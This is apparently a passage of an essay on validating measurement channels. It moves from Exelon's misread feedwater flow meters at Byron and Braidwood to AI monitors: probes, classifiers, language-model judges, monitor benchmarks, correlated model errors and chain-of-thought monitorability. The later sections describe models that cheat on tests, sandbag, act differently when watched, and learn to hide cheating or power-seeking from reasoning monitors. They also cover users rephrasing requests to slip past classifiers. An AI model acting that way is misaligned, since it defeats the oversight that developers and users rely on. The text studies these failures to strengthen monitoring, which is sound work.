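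*Public Meeting to Discuss Operation Above the Licensed Thermal Power Limits* (Hills, 2003) includes Exelon's account of its repeated investigations. In February 2002 an internal review found anomalies in how fast Byron was using up its fuel, and the plant stopped applying the corrections. The company's fuel specialists then judged the burn-up to be within the predicted range, and the plant resumed the corrections. The next month the meter's vendor and Exelon's engineers examined the pipes, cables, software and procedures, and concluded that the meters were working as designed. In October 2002 another evaluation did not establish the cause of the difference between the plants. Byron acknowledged that its own evaluator dissented, but concluded that the meters were within tolerance, citing the earlier reviews by the vendor and a company expert.

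Most of these reviews checked whether Exelon had installed and used the meters according to the vendor's method. They could all have been right about that even if the method itself was wrong. The fuel evidence was more independent, but its uncertainty was large enough to hide an error of a percent or two.

In 2003 Exelon added an ultrasonic meter to the common header, the large pipe that feeds the four separate lines, and compared its reading with the sum of the readings from the four lines. The two agreed at Braidwood 1. *Supplement One to Licensee Event Report (LER) 454-2003-003-00* (Kuczynski, 2004) reports that at Byron 1, in August, they differed by 1.572 percent, above the limit of 0.70 percent. Some of the meters on the separate lines, but not the header meter, also showed noise, which Exelon traced to pressure pulses in the pipes. Exelon stopped using the corrections at Byron and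 reduced power.

By Duhem's reasoning, the failed comparison could have condemned the line meters, the header meter or both. Exelon blamed the noisy ones and took the header as its reference. The final review then measured the flow with a radioactive tracer. In tests of this kind, technicians inject tracer at a known rate *q* and concentration *c*<sub>1</sub>, let it mix with the water and measure the concentration *c*<sub>2</sub> downstream. The flow is then approximately

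*Q* = *q* · *c*<sub>1</sub>/*c*<sub>2</sub>

The result does not depend on eddies or on how the water's speed varies across the pipe, provided the tracer mixes fully. It showed that the header meter also read low and that the venturis had been accurate all along. Kuczynski acknowledges that noise was an incomplete explanation, because the header meter had been wrong even without noise.

The estimates of overpower rose accordingly.

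| Reactor | First notice, August 2003 | Exelon, September 2003 | Reported by March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | About 1.5% | Up to 1.6% | 2.62% |
| Byron 2 | About 0.6% | Up to 0.4% | 1.88% |
| Braidwood 1 | Judged acceptable | Not affected | 1.07% |
| Braidwood 2 | Up to 0.8% | Up to 0.3% | 1.21% |

Braidwood 1 is the most instructive of the four. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003* (2003) records that Exelon found the reactor acceptable after comparing the header and line meters. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 2, 2004* (2004) records Exelon's notice that the reactor had also exceeded its limit. Regnault's kind of test had exposed a real fault at Byron 1 because noise made some meters differ from others. At Braidwood 1 the meters agreed, so Exelon concluded that they were accurate.

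The excess power had little effect on safety. Exelon's analyses of accidents at the higher power still met their acceptance criteria. The NRC was more troubled by how long the company had taken. Hills wrote that the matter would not have been resolved in time without the agency's involvement. Kuczynski's list of causes includes the lack of a questioning attitude and the failure to use a diagnostic tool that could have found the noise.

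### Why the better meter was wrong

The ultrasonic meter did improve accuracy in a long, straight laboratory test pipe, but the calibration was a surrogate, in Franklin's sense, that did not resemble the plant closely enough. Lyon (2006) explains the problem in *CROSSFLOW*, a set of draft NRC documents. The meter measures the speed of eddies near the centre of the pipe, and a factor found in the laboratory converts this to the average speed. The factor is right only if the flow has the same profile in the plant as in the laboratory. Feedwater pipes in power stations are rarely long and straight enough for that, and in some cases the water was swirling.

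The vendor answered that the meter needed only "stable flow". Its installers looked for a place where the reading stayed constant as they moved the meter along and around the pipe. Lyon objects that this defines the water's condition by the instrument's response. This is a small case of the regress, because the meter is accurate where the flow is suitable, and its own steady reading is the evidence that the flow is suitable. According to comments on the draft in the NRC's files, a profile can also be stable without anyone knowing its shape.

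Lyon also rejects using one CROSSFLOW meter to calibrate another. The draft treats a tracer or a recently cleaned and calibrated venturi more favorably, with conditions on each. By 2006 the NRC had found that the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had run both its reactors above their limit for two years while its owner was trying to show that the meters were accurate enough for a power increase. In September 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of the meter for new uses (NRC, 2007).

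### What stops the regress

The comments on Lyon's draft argued that, since the NRC was saying reactors had exceeded their power limits, it should describe the basis for the other, "presumably more accurate", estimate of power. At Byron that basis was a tracer test, and a determined sceptic could ask what had validated the tracer.

Traceability helps resolve doubts about a reference. It is an unbroken chain of documented comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, that leads back to a national standard. A flow laboratory, for example, can measure flow in terms of mass and time by weighing the water collected in a tank and timing its collection. The chain ends at a definition. Since 2019, scientists have defined the kilogram by fixing the value of a physical constant. Nobody has to check a definition against a better instrument, but laboratories must still show how accurately they can put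 it into practice, partly by comparing different methods. The NRC suspended its approval partly because the meter's calibration lacked traceability.

A laboratory calibration can be traceable and still not hold in the plant, as happened with the ultrasonic meters. Someone has to test it on the installed instrument, using a method that does not also assume the calibration holds there.

The first reference does not have to be perfect, either. Chang argues that scientists can begin with a standard they have only modest reason to trust, use it to learn more about the world, and then correct the standard with what they have learned. Regnault's air thermometer was one such standard. Physicists later used Lord Kelvin's theory of heat to define a temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and then worked out how far real gases departed from it. The corrections were small over the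 ordinary temperature range, but calculating them required decades of measurements made with imperfect thermometers.

A reference only needs to be accurate enough for the decision at hand. Lyon notes that one set of chemical tracer tests had a sensitivity about equal to the meter's claimed uncertainty of 0.5 percent. If the tracer and meter readings are each uncertain by that much, their difference is uncertain by about 0.7 percent. Such a test could not confirm that a meter was accurate to 0.5 percent, but it could easily reveal an error of 2.6 percent.

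Before operators know which instrument is right, they can often choose a course that is safe either way. When the meters disagreed in August 2003, Exelon went back to the uncorrected venturi readings, which gave a higher flow and therefore a higher estimate of power. Using them kept the reactors within their power limit whichever measurement was correct, but reduced electrical output by 32 megawatts at Byron 1 and 22 at Byron 2. The company also chose the safe course when the tracer test gave flows slightly above the venturis' and a preliminary calculation put the difference on Unit 1 outside the allowed tolerance. According to the *Synopsis of PORC Review of FW Tracer Test Results*, Byron held that reactor to 99.3 percent power while its engineers finished the analysis.

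## Checking the monitors of deployed AI systems

Exelon could settle its dispute over feedwater flow with a tracer test, because its pipes carried a definite amount of water. A company that monitors a deployed AI system can rarely measure directly what it wants to know, such as whether a user is planning a crime or whether the system cheated on a task. It has to check its monitors against people's judgements, other AI models and its own test cases.

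### The channels in use

Most AI monitoring concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Some of them work as agents, meaning that they also take actions such as editing files or making payments. An AI monitor channel runs from the system's text, internal state or actions to the alert or block that someone relies on. Developers use several kinds:

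- A language model reads the transcript of a conversation or task and judges whether it contains misbehaviour. It is flexible, but running it on every exchange is expensive.
- A classifier, usually a smaller model, sorts the text that users send or the system returns into harmful and harmless.
- A probe is a very small classifier that reads the system's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no cost.
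- A rule blocks or flags a fixed pattern, such as a payment above a limit.
- Human reviewers read a sample of exchanges, or those that another monitor has flagged.

Developers often combine monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check whether users are asking Google's language model for help with cyber attacks. In one arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the other 8 percent to a second language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed probes informed by this research.

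### How the standard checks carry over

Each kind of channel has rough counterparts to the three checks used in nuclear plants.

| Channel | Channel check | Functional test | Calibration | Changes that can degrade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading transcripts | A different model reads the same transcript | Planted transcripts with known misbehaviour | Adjusting its instructions or cut-off score on labelled transcripts | New kinds of task, longer transcripts |
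| Classifier on inputs or outputs | Another classifier scores the same text | Known harmful and harmless messages | Setting its threshold on labelled messages | New users, languages or slang |
| Probe | A text-based monitor judges the same exchange | Known requests run through the current model | Refitting the probe or its threshold to the current model | An update to the monitored model |
| Rule | A separate log of what happened | An action that the rule should block | Comparing blocked and allowed actions with the policy | New tools or file formats |
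| Human review | A second reviewer who has not seen the first verdict | Known cases placed in the queue | Comparing reviewers' verdicts with those of experts | Rising volume, unfamiliar subjects |

The functional tests have the same kind of gap as their nuclear counterpart. If a developer feeds a planted transcript straight to the monitor, the test does not show whether the logging system delivers every real transcript. If a monitor catches all of 300 planted cases, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 1 percent of cases like those, but has learned little about other kinds of misbehaviour.

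Calibration mostly means choosing a threshold, the score above which a monitor raises an alert, which plays the same role as a setpoint. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on labelled examples. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions 2. Suppose a lower threshold would catch another 10 percent of attacks but flag another 2 percent of ordinary traffic. The gain counts for 5 × 10 = 50 and the loss for 50 × 2 = 100, so the threshold stays where it is. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much Google wanted to avoid bothering ordinary users, so a developer with other priorities would choose a different threshold for the same probe.

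### Why missed cases are hard to count

Reviewers can count a monitor's false alarms by reading what it flagged. Its misses are scattered among everything it did not flag.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of which involve serious misuse. The monitor misses 10 percent of the misuse and raises false alarms on 1 percent of the rest, so it flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If reviewers read every flagged conversation, they will know the number of false alarms almost exactly. The ten missed cases are among roughly 990,000 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 of those has about a 10 percent chance of including any of the missed cases.

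If reviewers read such a sample and find no misuse, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged conversations involve misuse. But that could still be nearly 300 missed cases a day. Since the monitor caught 90, it could be missing 77 percent of the misuse. Even a large, expensive audit that finds no misuse therefore can't show whether the monitor misses almost none of it or three quarters of it.

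Reviewers can use their time better by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses may be more common. This method will not find misuse that the monitor scored as completely harmless. Reports of harm provide evidence from outside the monitor, but they arrive late and cover only harm that someone noticed and traced to the system.

Labels are expensive even without this problem. Practitioners surveyed in *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reported difficulties with labelling costs, noisy alerts, and setting up accurate detection of changes in the data.

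### AutoMonitor-Bench

Developers know the right answer to a planted case in advance, so they can count the monitor's misses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of these cases for language models that act as monitors. It has 1,505 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response contains misbehavior and the other does not.

Of the test cases, 1,172 concern safety and permission violations, such as insecure code. Another 962 concern sycophancy and bias, in which a model gives a wrong answer because of a hint in the question. The remaining 876 concern specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the task.

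To make the labels reliable, Yang and colleagues kept a sycophancy case only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted wrong answer with it. For specification gaming, two reviewers had to agree. These criteria exclude many of the ambiguous cases that arise in deployment, so the test may be easier than real use in that respect.

They tested 22 models, mostly inexpensive ones, since running a monitor on all traffic is costly. Miss rates ranged from below 10 percent to about 70 percent. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The wording of the instructions also mattered. The table compares four monitors when they gave only a verdict and when they also had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported.

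| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

Asking the monitors to quote evidence reduced misses for all four but increased false alarms for three. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this made a pass more informative and an alert less so. When the monitor gives only a verdict, a pass multiplies the odds that a response is harmless by 0.64/0.15, or about 4.3, and an alert multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 0.85/0.36, or about 2.4. When it must also quote evidence, the multiplier is 6 for a pass and 1.6 for an alert.

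None of these false-alarm rates would be workable on a million mostly harmless conversations a day. At 36 percent, the monitor would flag about 360,000 of them. Real traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because some of the harmless test responses answered requests that contained a temptation to cheat, which may have made those responses look suspicious.

The researchers also fine-tuned monitors, which means training an existing model further on particular examples. Training on insecure code cut the rate at which one model, Qwen3-8B, missed insecure code from 14.8 to 0.3 percent, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in code from 43 to 90 percent. If 10 percent of real misbehaviour were specification gaming in code and the rest were insecure code, the monitor would miss about 9 percent overall, roughly 30 times the rate that a test on insecure code alone would suggest. A smaller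 model trained on the full set of 153,581 examples also got worse at detecting specification gaming in code, missing 70 percent of cases compared with 49 percent before training.

### Probes under changed conditions

A probe can work well on short requests but fail when the same kind of request appears in a long document. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short inputs and tested them on very long ones, many close to a million tokens (words or parts of words).

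| Monitor | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs | False alarms, long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which weights tokens by apparent relevance | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest short-window average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
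| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging scores over a whole input dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and all others score zero. The average is 1 in an input of 1,000 tokens but only about 0.001 in one of 900,000. Taking the highest average over any short window avoids this, because harmless text elsewhere cannot lower it. But a long input also offers more chances for a harmless passage to score high, and one probe that relied on maximum scores flagged 82 percent of the long harmless inputs. Training on long inputs also worked, but training cost 22 times as much.

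The averaging probe would have passed a functional test that used only short requests, with a miss rate of about 14 percent. Users' inputs would then have become longer, while the probe and the model it read stayed the same.

Updates to the monitored model cause a different problem. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models and retested the unchanged probes after twelve kinds of model update. Duan measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

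After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing costs, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43 to 54 percent of tests, depending on the method, and in about 14 percent it fell below 0.70, which Duan counted as failure. Probes for personal information degraded most, with large drops in 57 percent of tests across all updates, compared with 8 percent for a probe related to refusals.

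A small fall in AUC can hide a larger practical loss. For a probe that detects high-stakes requests, AUC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of these requests it caught with false alarms allowed on 1 percent of harmless cases fell by a median of nearly 12 percentage points.

The updated models usually still contained the information. New probes trained on them recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the signal to a different pattern of activations. In a set of targeted repairs, Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without using labels, which restored all 111 stale probes that needed repair. This is more like recalibrating a drifted transmitter than replacing a leaking one. The 2,520 tests covered only two fairly small models, so they are weaker evidence about large deployed systems than their number suggests.

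Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe a way to carry a probe over when one model replaces another. They represent each case by how similar its activations are to those of several hundred shared examples, so the probe no longer depends on how a particular model arranges its activations. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of their advantage over guessing.

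But one transferred probe, which predicted whether a model would solve a math problem, scored only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance. A probe trained directly on that model scored 0.79, so the signal was present. Probes for trivia questions transferred to the same model very well, so a developer can't assume that successful transfer on one task will carry over to another.

In the safety tests, the reference labels came from another AI monitor, the language model Llama Guard, which classed each response as safe or unsafe. The probes learned to reproduce these labels, so a high score shows that a probe agrees with Llama Guard, including on cases that Llama Guard gets wrong. Unsafe responses were also rare for the newer models, at 1.0 to 4.8 percent. A test set of 200 responses would contain only about two to ten unsafe ones, too few for a precise result.

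### When checks of a probe conflict

Suppose a company fine-tunes its AI system on Monday. On Tuesday, the company's probe flags 98 of 100 planted harmful requests, but a language model reading transcripts flags 30 real conversations that the probe did not flag.

The company should find out where the planted requests entered the channel. If the test used activations saved from the old model, it bypassed the part that had changed, just as a functional test at a nuclear plant bypasses the transmitter. The pass would then be no evidence of how well the probe works on the updated model. If the requests went through the updated model, the company can compare their length, language and subject with those of the 30 disputed conversations.

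People should then label the disputed conversations without seeing how either monitor classified them. If 25 are harmful, the probe has a gap that the planted requests do not cover. If only two are harmful, the language model is probably too sensitive, although the probe still missed two cases. This check leaves out harmful conversations that both monitors missed. While it investigates, the company can run the language model on all traffic at extra cost or return to the previous version of its system.

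### Language models that make the same mistakes

Comparing two AI monitors is useful only if they do not usually fail together, and there is good evidence that language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This measure excludes agreement that arises because both models are right.

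| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose two models are both wrong on 15 percent of questions, and someone accepts an answer whenever the models agree. If the models give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those questions, that person will accept wrong answers to 9 percent of all questions. If the models' errors were random, it would be 5 percent.

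In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a basic architecture with about 8. Choosing an unrelated model should therefore help, but only partly, because more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others by comparing answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted mistakes they also made. The effect was especially strong for models from the same developer or family.

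Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more general measure of agreement beyond chance, which they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The expected value is the agreement that two models with the same accuracies would have if they made independent errors. It depends on accuracy because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. For example, two models that are each right 90 percent of the time on four-option questions should both be right on 81 percent of them and choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3 percent (0.1 × 0.1/3), for an expected agreement of 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 88 percent, κ is (0.880 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. When a model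 gives a probability for each option, CAPA uses those probabilities instead of only the top choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

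Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Difficulty, one of Knight and Leveson's explanations for shared mistakes, accounts for little of this trend because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Goel and colleagues did not establish what causes the trend or show that similarity itself makes judges give higher scores.

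Neither study tested whether models miss the same misbehaviour, and exam questions are an imperfect substitute. The studies' results still make it unsafe to assume that two monitors fail independently. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found in tests on payment approval that monitors reading the same evidence tend to fail together.

Shared errors also distort a common way to estimate missed cases. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. A developer can do the same with two monitors:

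estimated total ≈ (cases caught by A × cases caught by B)/cases caught by both

Suppose there are 100 cases of misuse and two monitors each catch 60. If the monitors work independently, they should have about 36 catches in common, and the formula gives the right total of 100. If the same cases are easy for both monitors and they have 50 catches in common, the formula gives only 72. Monitor A would then appear to miss 17 percent of cases when it really misses 40 percent.

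A different kind of evidence should help more than another language model that reads the same transcript. For instance, a payment record can show whether money moved even if the transcript is misleading. The developer should still trace each check back to its sources, because even a probe and a text classifier can share labelling mistakes if the developer trained both on labels from one model.

### Official guidance

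The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risks and a supplementary profile for generative AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that both the profile and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for monitoring after deployment. However, following NIST's framework and signing the EU code are both voluntary. The monitoring uses data on how companies integrate a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents occur. Incident data are particularly useful for checking a monitor because they can come from other sources.

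According to *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), continuous monitoring supports the NIST framework's "manage" function, which includes detecting and responding to changes that could make a system less trustworthy. This is much less specific than the fixed time limits for an inoperable reactor channel.

Monitoring practice also varies. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry sources, lists difficulties in setting thresholds and tracing problems to their causes, as well as a lack of accepted standards. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. It argues for statistical tests that need few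 labels, because most monitoring programmes lack labels.

### Where the comparison with instruments breaks down

No physical law predicts what an AI monitor should report. An engineer can use steam tables to check which of two pressure readings fits a measured temperature, but no equation relates a transcript to the honesty of the system that wrote it. Developers can verify the results of some tasks, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a file has changed. For many other tasks, they have to check the monitor against human judgement, and careful reviewers may disagree.

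The people and models being monitored can also respond to the monitor, unlike the pressure in a vessel, which does not change because a transmitter is measuring it. Users who want to avoid a classifier can rephrase their requests until one gets through. If a monitor catches 95 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting past it at least once. Coverage calculations for instruments do not account for this, because they assume that faults are not chosen to evade the test. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and training can teach it to hide signs of misbehaviour, which is a particular concern when the monitor reads its chain of thought.

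AI monitors also have no settled specified function. For a pressurizer channel, the limit comes from an accident analysis. If an AI monitor's function is to "detect misuse", its developer still has to decide what counts as misuse and how many cases the monitor may miss. Duan's limit of 0.70 and the weights Kramár and colleagues used are reasonable for their studies, but they don't come from an analysis of harm. Without an agreed limit, two engineers can accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the monitor is fit for use.

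Methods from nuclear plants and aviation are still useful here because each of these differences makes independent checks more important. Engineers who can't check a monitor against a physical law need other independent checks, such as outcome records or labels from people who have not seen the monitor's output. If a model or its users may adapt to a monitor, the developer needs some tests that were not used to train the model and that users cannot learn to predict. Where no function has been specified, writing one down before a conflict arises prevents anyone from adjusting the standard to suit the result.

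Some of the engineering ideas carry over. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries to measure how consistently AI agents behave, how well they cope with changed conditions, whether their confidence predicts failure, and how much harm their failures cause. Across 15 models, reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The study covers agents rather than monitors and excludes deliberate attacks, so it supports borrowing the methods to check for accidental failures in monitors, but not to deal with users trying to evade detection.

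A sufficiently independent check may not exist. A company can compare an agent's payments with bank records, but for a conversation about dangerous chemistry it may have only the opinions of a few experts. Their labels will be slow and expensive to collect, and the experts may share blind spots. The company can still decide in advance how to respond if the experts disagree with the monitor. For example, it could limit what the system may discuss until someone has resolved the conflict.

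## Whether a degraded chain of thought can still be relied on as a monitor channel

When no bank record or test result can settle a dispute about an AI system, its developer can look at how the system reached its answer. Many recent language models write a chain of thought, which is their working in ordinary language, before they answer or act. Another model can read this text and raise an alert if it contains signs of misbehaviour. If a coding agent plans to tamper with tests so that a broken program passes, its chain of thought may contain the plan before the agent changes any files. Few other checks warn this early, so developers have kept using the channel even after learning that their own training may have damaged it.

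### Why the text can carry a signal

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought should be informative. Both come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. First, if the grader is not shown the reasoning, writing down a bad plan does not lower the model's score. Second, training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the text tends to contain working that contributes to the answer.

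The way models compute also gives some reason to rely on the chain of thought. A model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its layers. A long calculation needs more steps than one pass allows, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, relies on a limited form of this argument. Anthropic accepts that the reasoning text may leave out important facts, but argues that if a topic is missing, the model is probably not doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it. In one test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that it was not hiding a code in the wording.

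A chain of thought doesn't have to record every step to be useful to a monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. A monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the reasoning. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, rather than whether the text is a complete account of the computation.

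A model may need its reasoning to solve a task and still leave out of that reasoning something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*) tested models from two families on tasks that included difficult medical diagnoses. They counted reasoning as necessary if the model would give the target answer less than 1 percent of the time without it. On the diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent. The models almost never mentioned either influence in their reasoning.

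One possible explanation is that the model needs the text for one part of the task, such as converting laboratory values, but takes the patient's sex into account in a single forward pass. Bürger and colleagues expect the text to be reliable only when the monitored property itself requires many consecutive steps. Planning to sabotage a large program probably requires them, but noticing that a conversation looks like a test may not.

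### What happens when a grader reads the reasoning

Suppose a model can solve a task honestly or cheat, and can either mention the cheating in its reasoning or leave it out. The scores below are invented.

| Behaviour | Score if the grader sees only the answer | Score if the grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
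| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the middle column, training encourages cheating but gives the model no reason to hide it, so a monitor can find the problem. In the last column, the model scores best by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. The same training that encourages cheating may then also remove the evidence, so the reasoning looks cleaner than before while the model still cheats.

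Developers can cause similar damage without grading the reasoning directly. Length limits encourage a model to leave things out. Training pressure on its final answers can also affect its reasoning. A new model trained on an older model's reasoning may inherit its omissions.

### OpenAI's tests and their score

In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, to track whether its models were becoming harder to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, divide them into three types:

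- In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the model solves a problem that has only a few known solution methods, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning.
- In an outcome-property test, something outside the reasoning shows what the model did. If it passes the tests on an impossible coding task, for instance, it must have cheated.

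The score, g-mean<sup>2</sup>, multiplies the true positive rate (the share of real cases the monitor flags) by the true negative rate (the share of other cases it doesn't flag). Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 200 runs, and the monitor flags 40 of those 50 and leaves 135 of the other 150 unflagged. The score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Flagging runs by coin toss would score 0.25, and flagging every run would score zero.

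The score does not depend on how often the model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. For the same reason, it does not measure what share of alerts are correct. If the model cheated in only 5 of 1,000 runs, the same monitor would catch four of those runs and raise about 100 false alarms, but it would still score 0.72.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer in 20 percent of runs without the hint and 80 percent with it. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 80 percentage points, so it influenced at least 75 percent of the hinted answers. If the monitor reports an influence in 45 percent of the hinted answers, its adjusted true positive rate is 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one for runs without the hint and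 one for runs in which the model saw the hint but chose another answer. If these are 1.00 and 0.81, their geometric mean is 0.90, and multiplying it by the adjusted true positive rate gives a score of 0.54.

Bürger and colleagues use the same adjusted true positive rate but drop the true negative part. A hint can affect a model's thinking even when the model doesn't choose the hinted answer, so researchers usually cannot be sure that such a run is a true negative.

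Most of the leading models OpenAI tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In two large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed mostly steady, apart from a marked dip in the middle of one run. Results were among the weakest on a test of whether models side with the user in personal disputes. Monitors also missed some false claims to have finished a task, which a model can make with little reasoning.

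The evidence is less independent than it could be because all the monitors were OpenAI models. The earlier work on correlated errors suggests that a monitor may read a related model's text unusually well or share its blind spots. Guan and colleagues say this may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's own models. They also found a few cases in training where text in a model's final answer, seemingly designed to fool the grader, fooled both the grader and the monitor.

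To test whether the evaluations would detect damage, Guan and colleagues deliberately caused some. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score dropped sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, and some of its reasoning eventually consisted of filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including cheating on its tasks. Only one of the 13 evaluations detected a change, and the drop was small. Guan and colleagues suspect that the topics rarely came up in training, so the penalty had little effect. The experiment still shows that narrow damage can leave the overall score almost unchanged.

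The score can also fall when nothing is wrong with the channel. During one training run, it appeared to drop on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the researchers were scoring the monitor on random variation. When there is no true effect, about half of noisy estimates still come out above zero, and the original method kept all of those. The corrected method uses some of the samples to decide whether an effect exists and the rest to score the monitor. It marks the later part of that run as too unreliable to report.

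### The grading accident at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that graders had been able to read the reasoning of some recent models during reinforcement learning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a second-hand account of OpenAI's investigation. Redwood saw a draft of OpenAI's findings, and OpenAI revised it in response to the group's criticisms.

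The affected grader had scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to detect this kind of grading and ran it on past training. It argued that the damage was probably small because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

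Redwood mostly agreed, judging that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. For example, if the news had raised someone's estimate of a risk from 1 to 2 percent, the evidence would lower it to 1.2 percent.

The remaining concern is a case Redwood imagines, in which the model's reasoning mentions wanting power in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories and the grader lowers the score only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without losing them. The rest of its reasoning would stay the same, so the monitorability score would not change.

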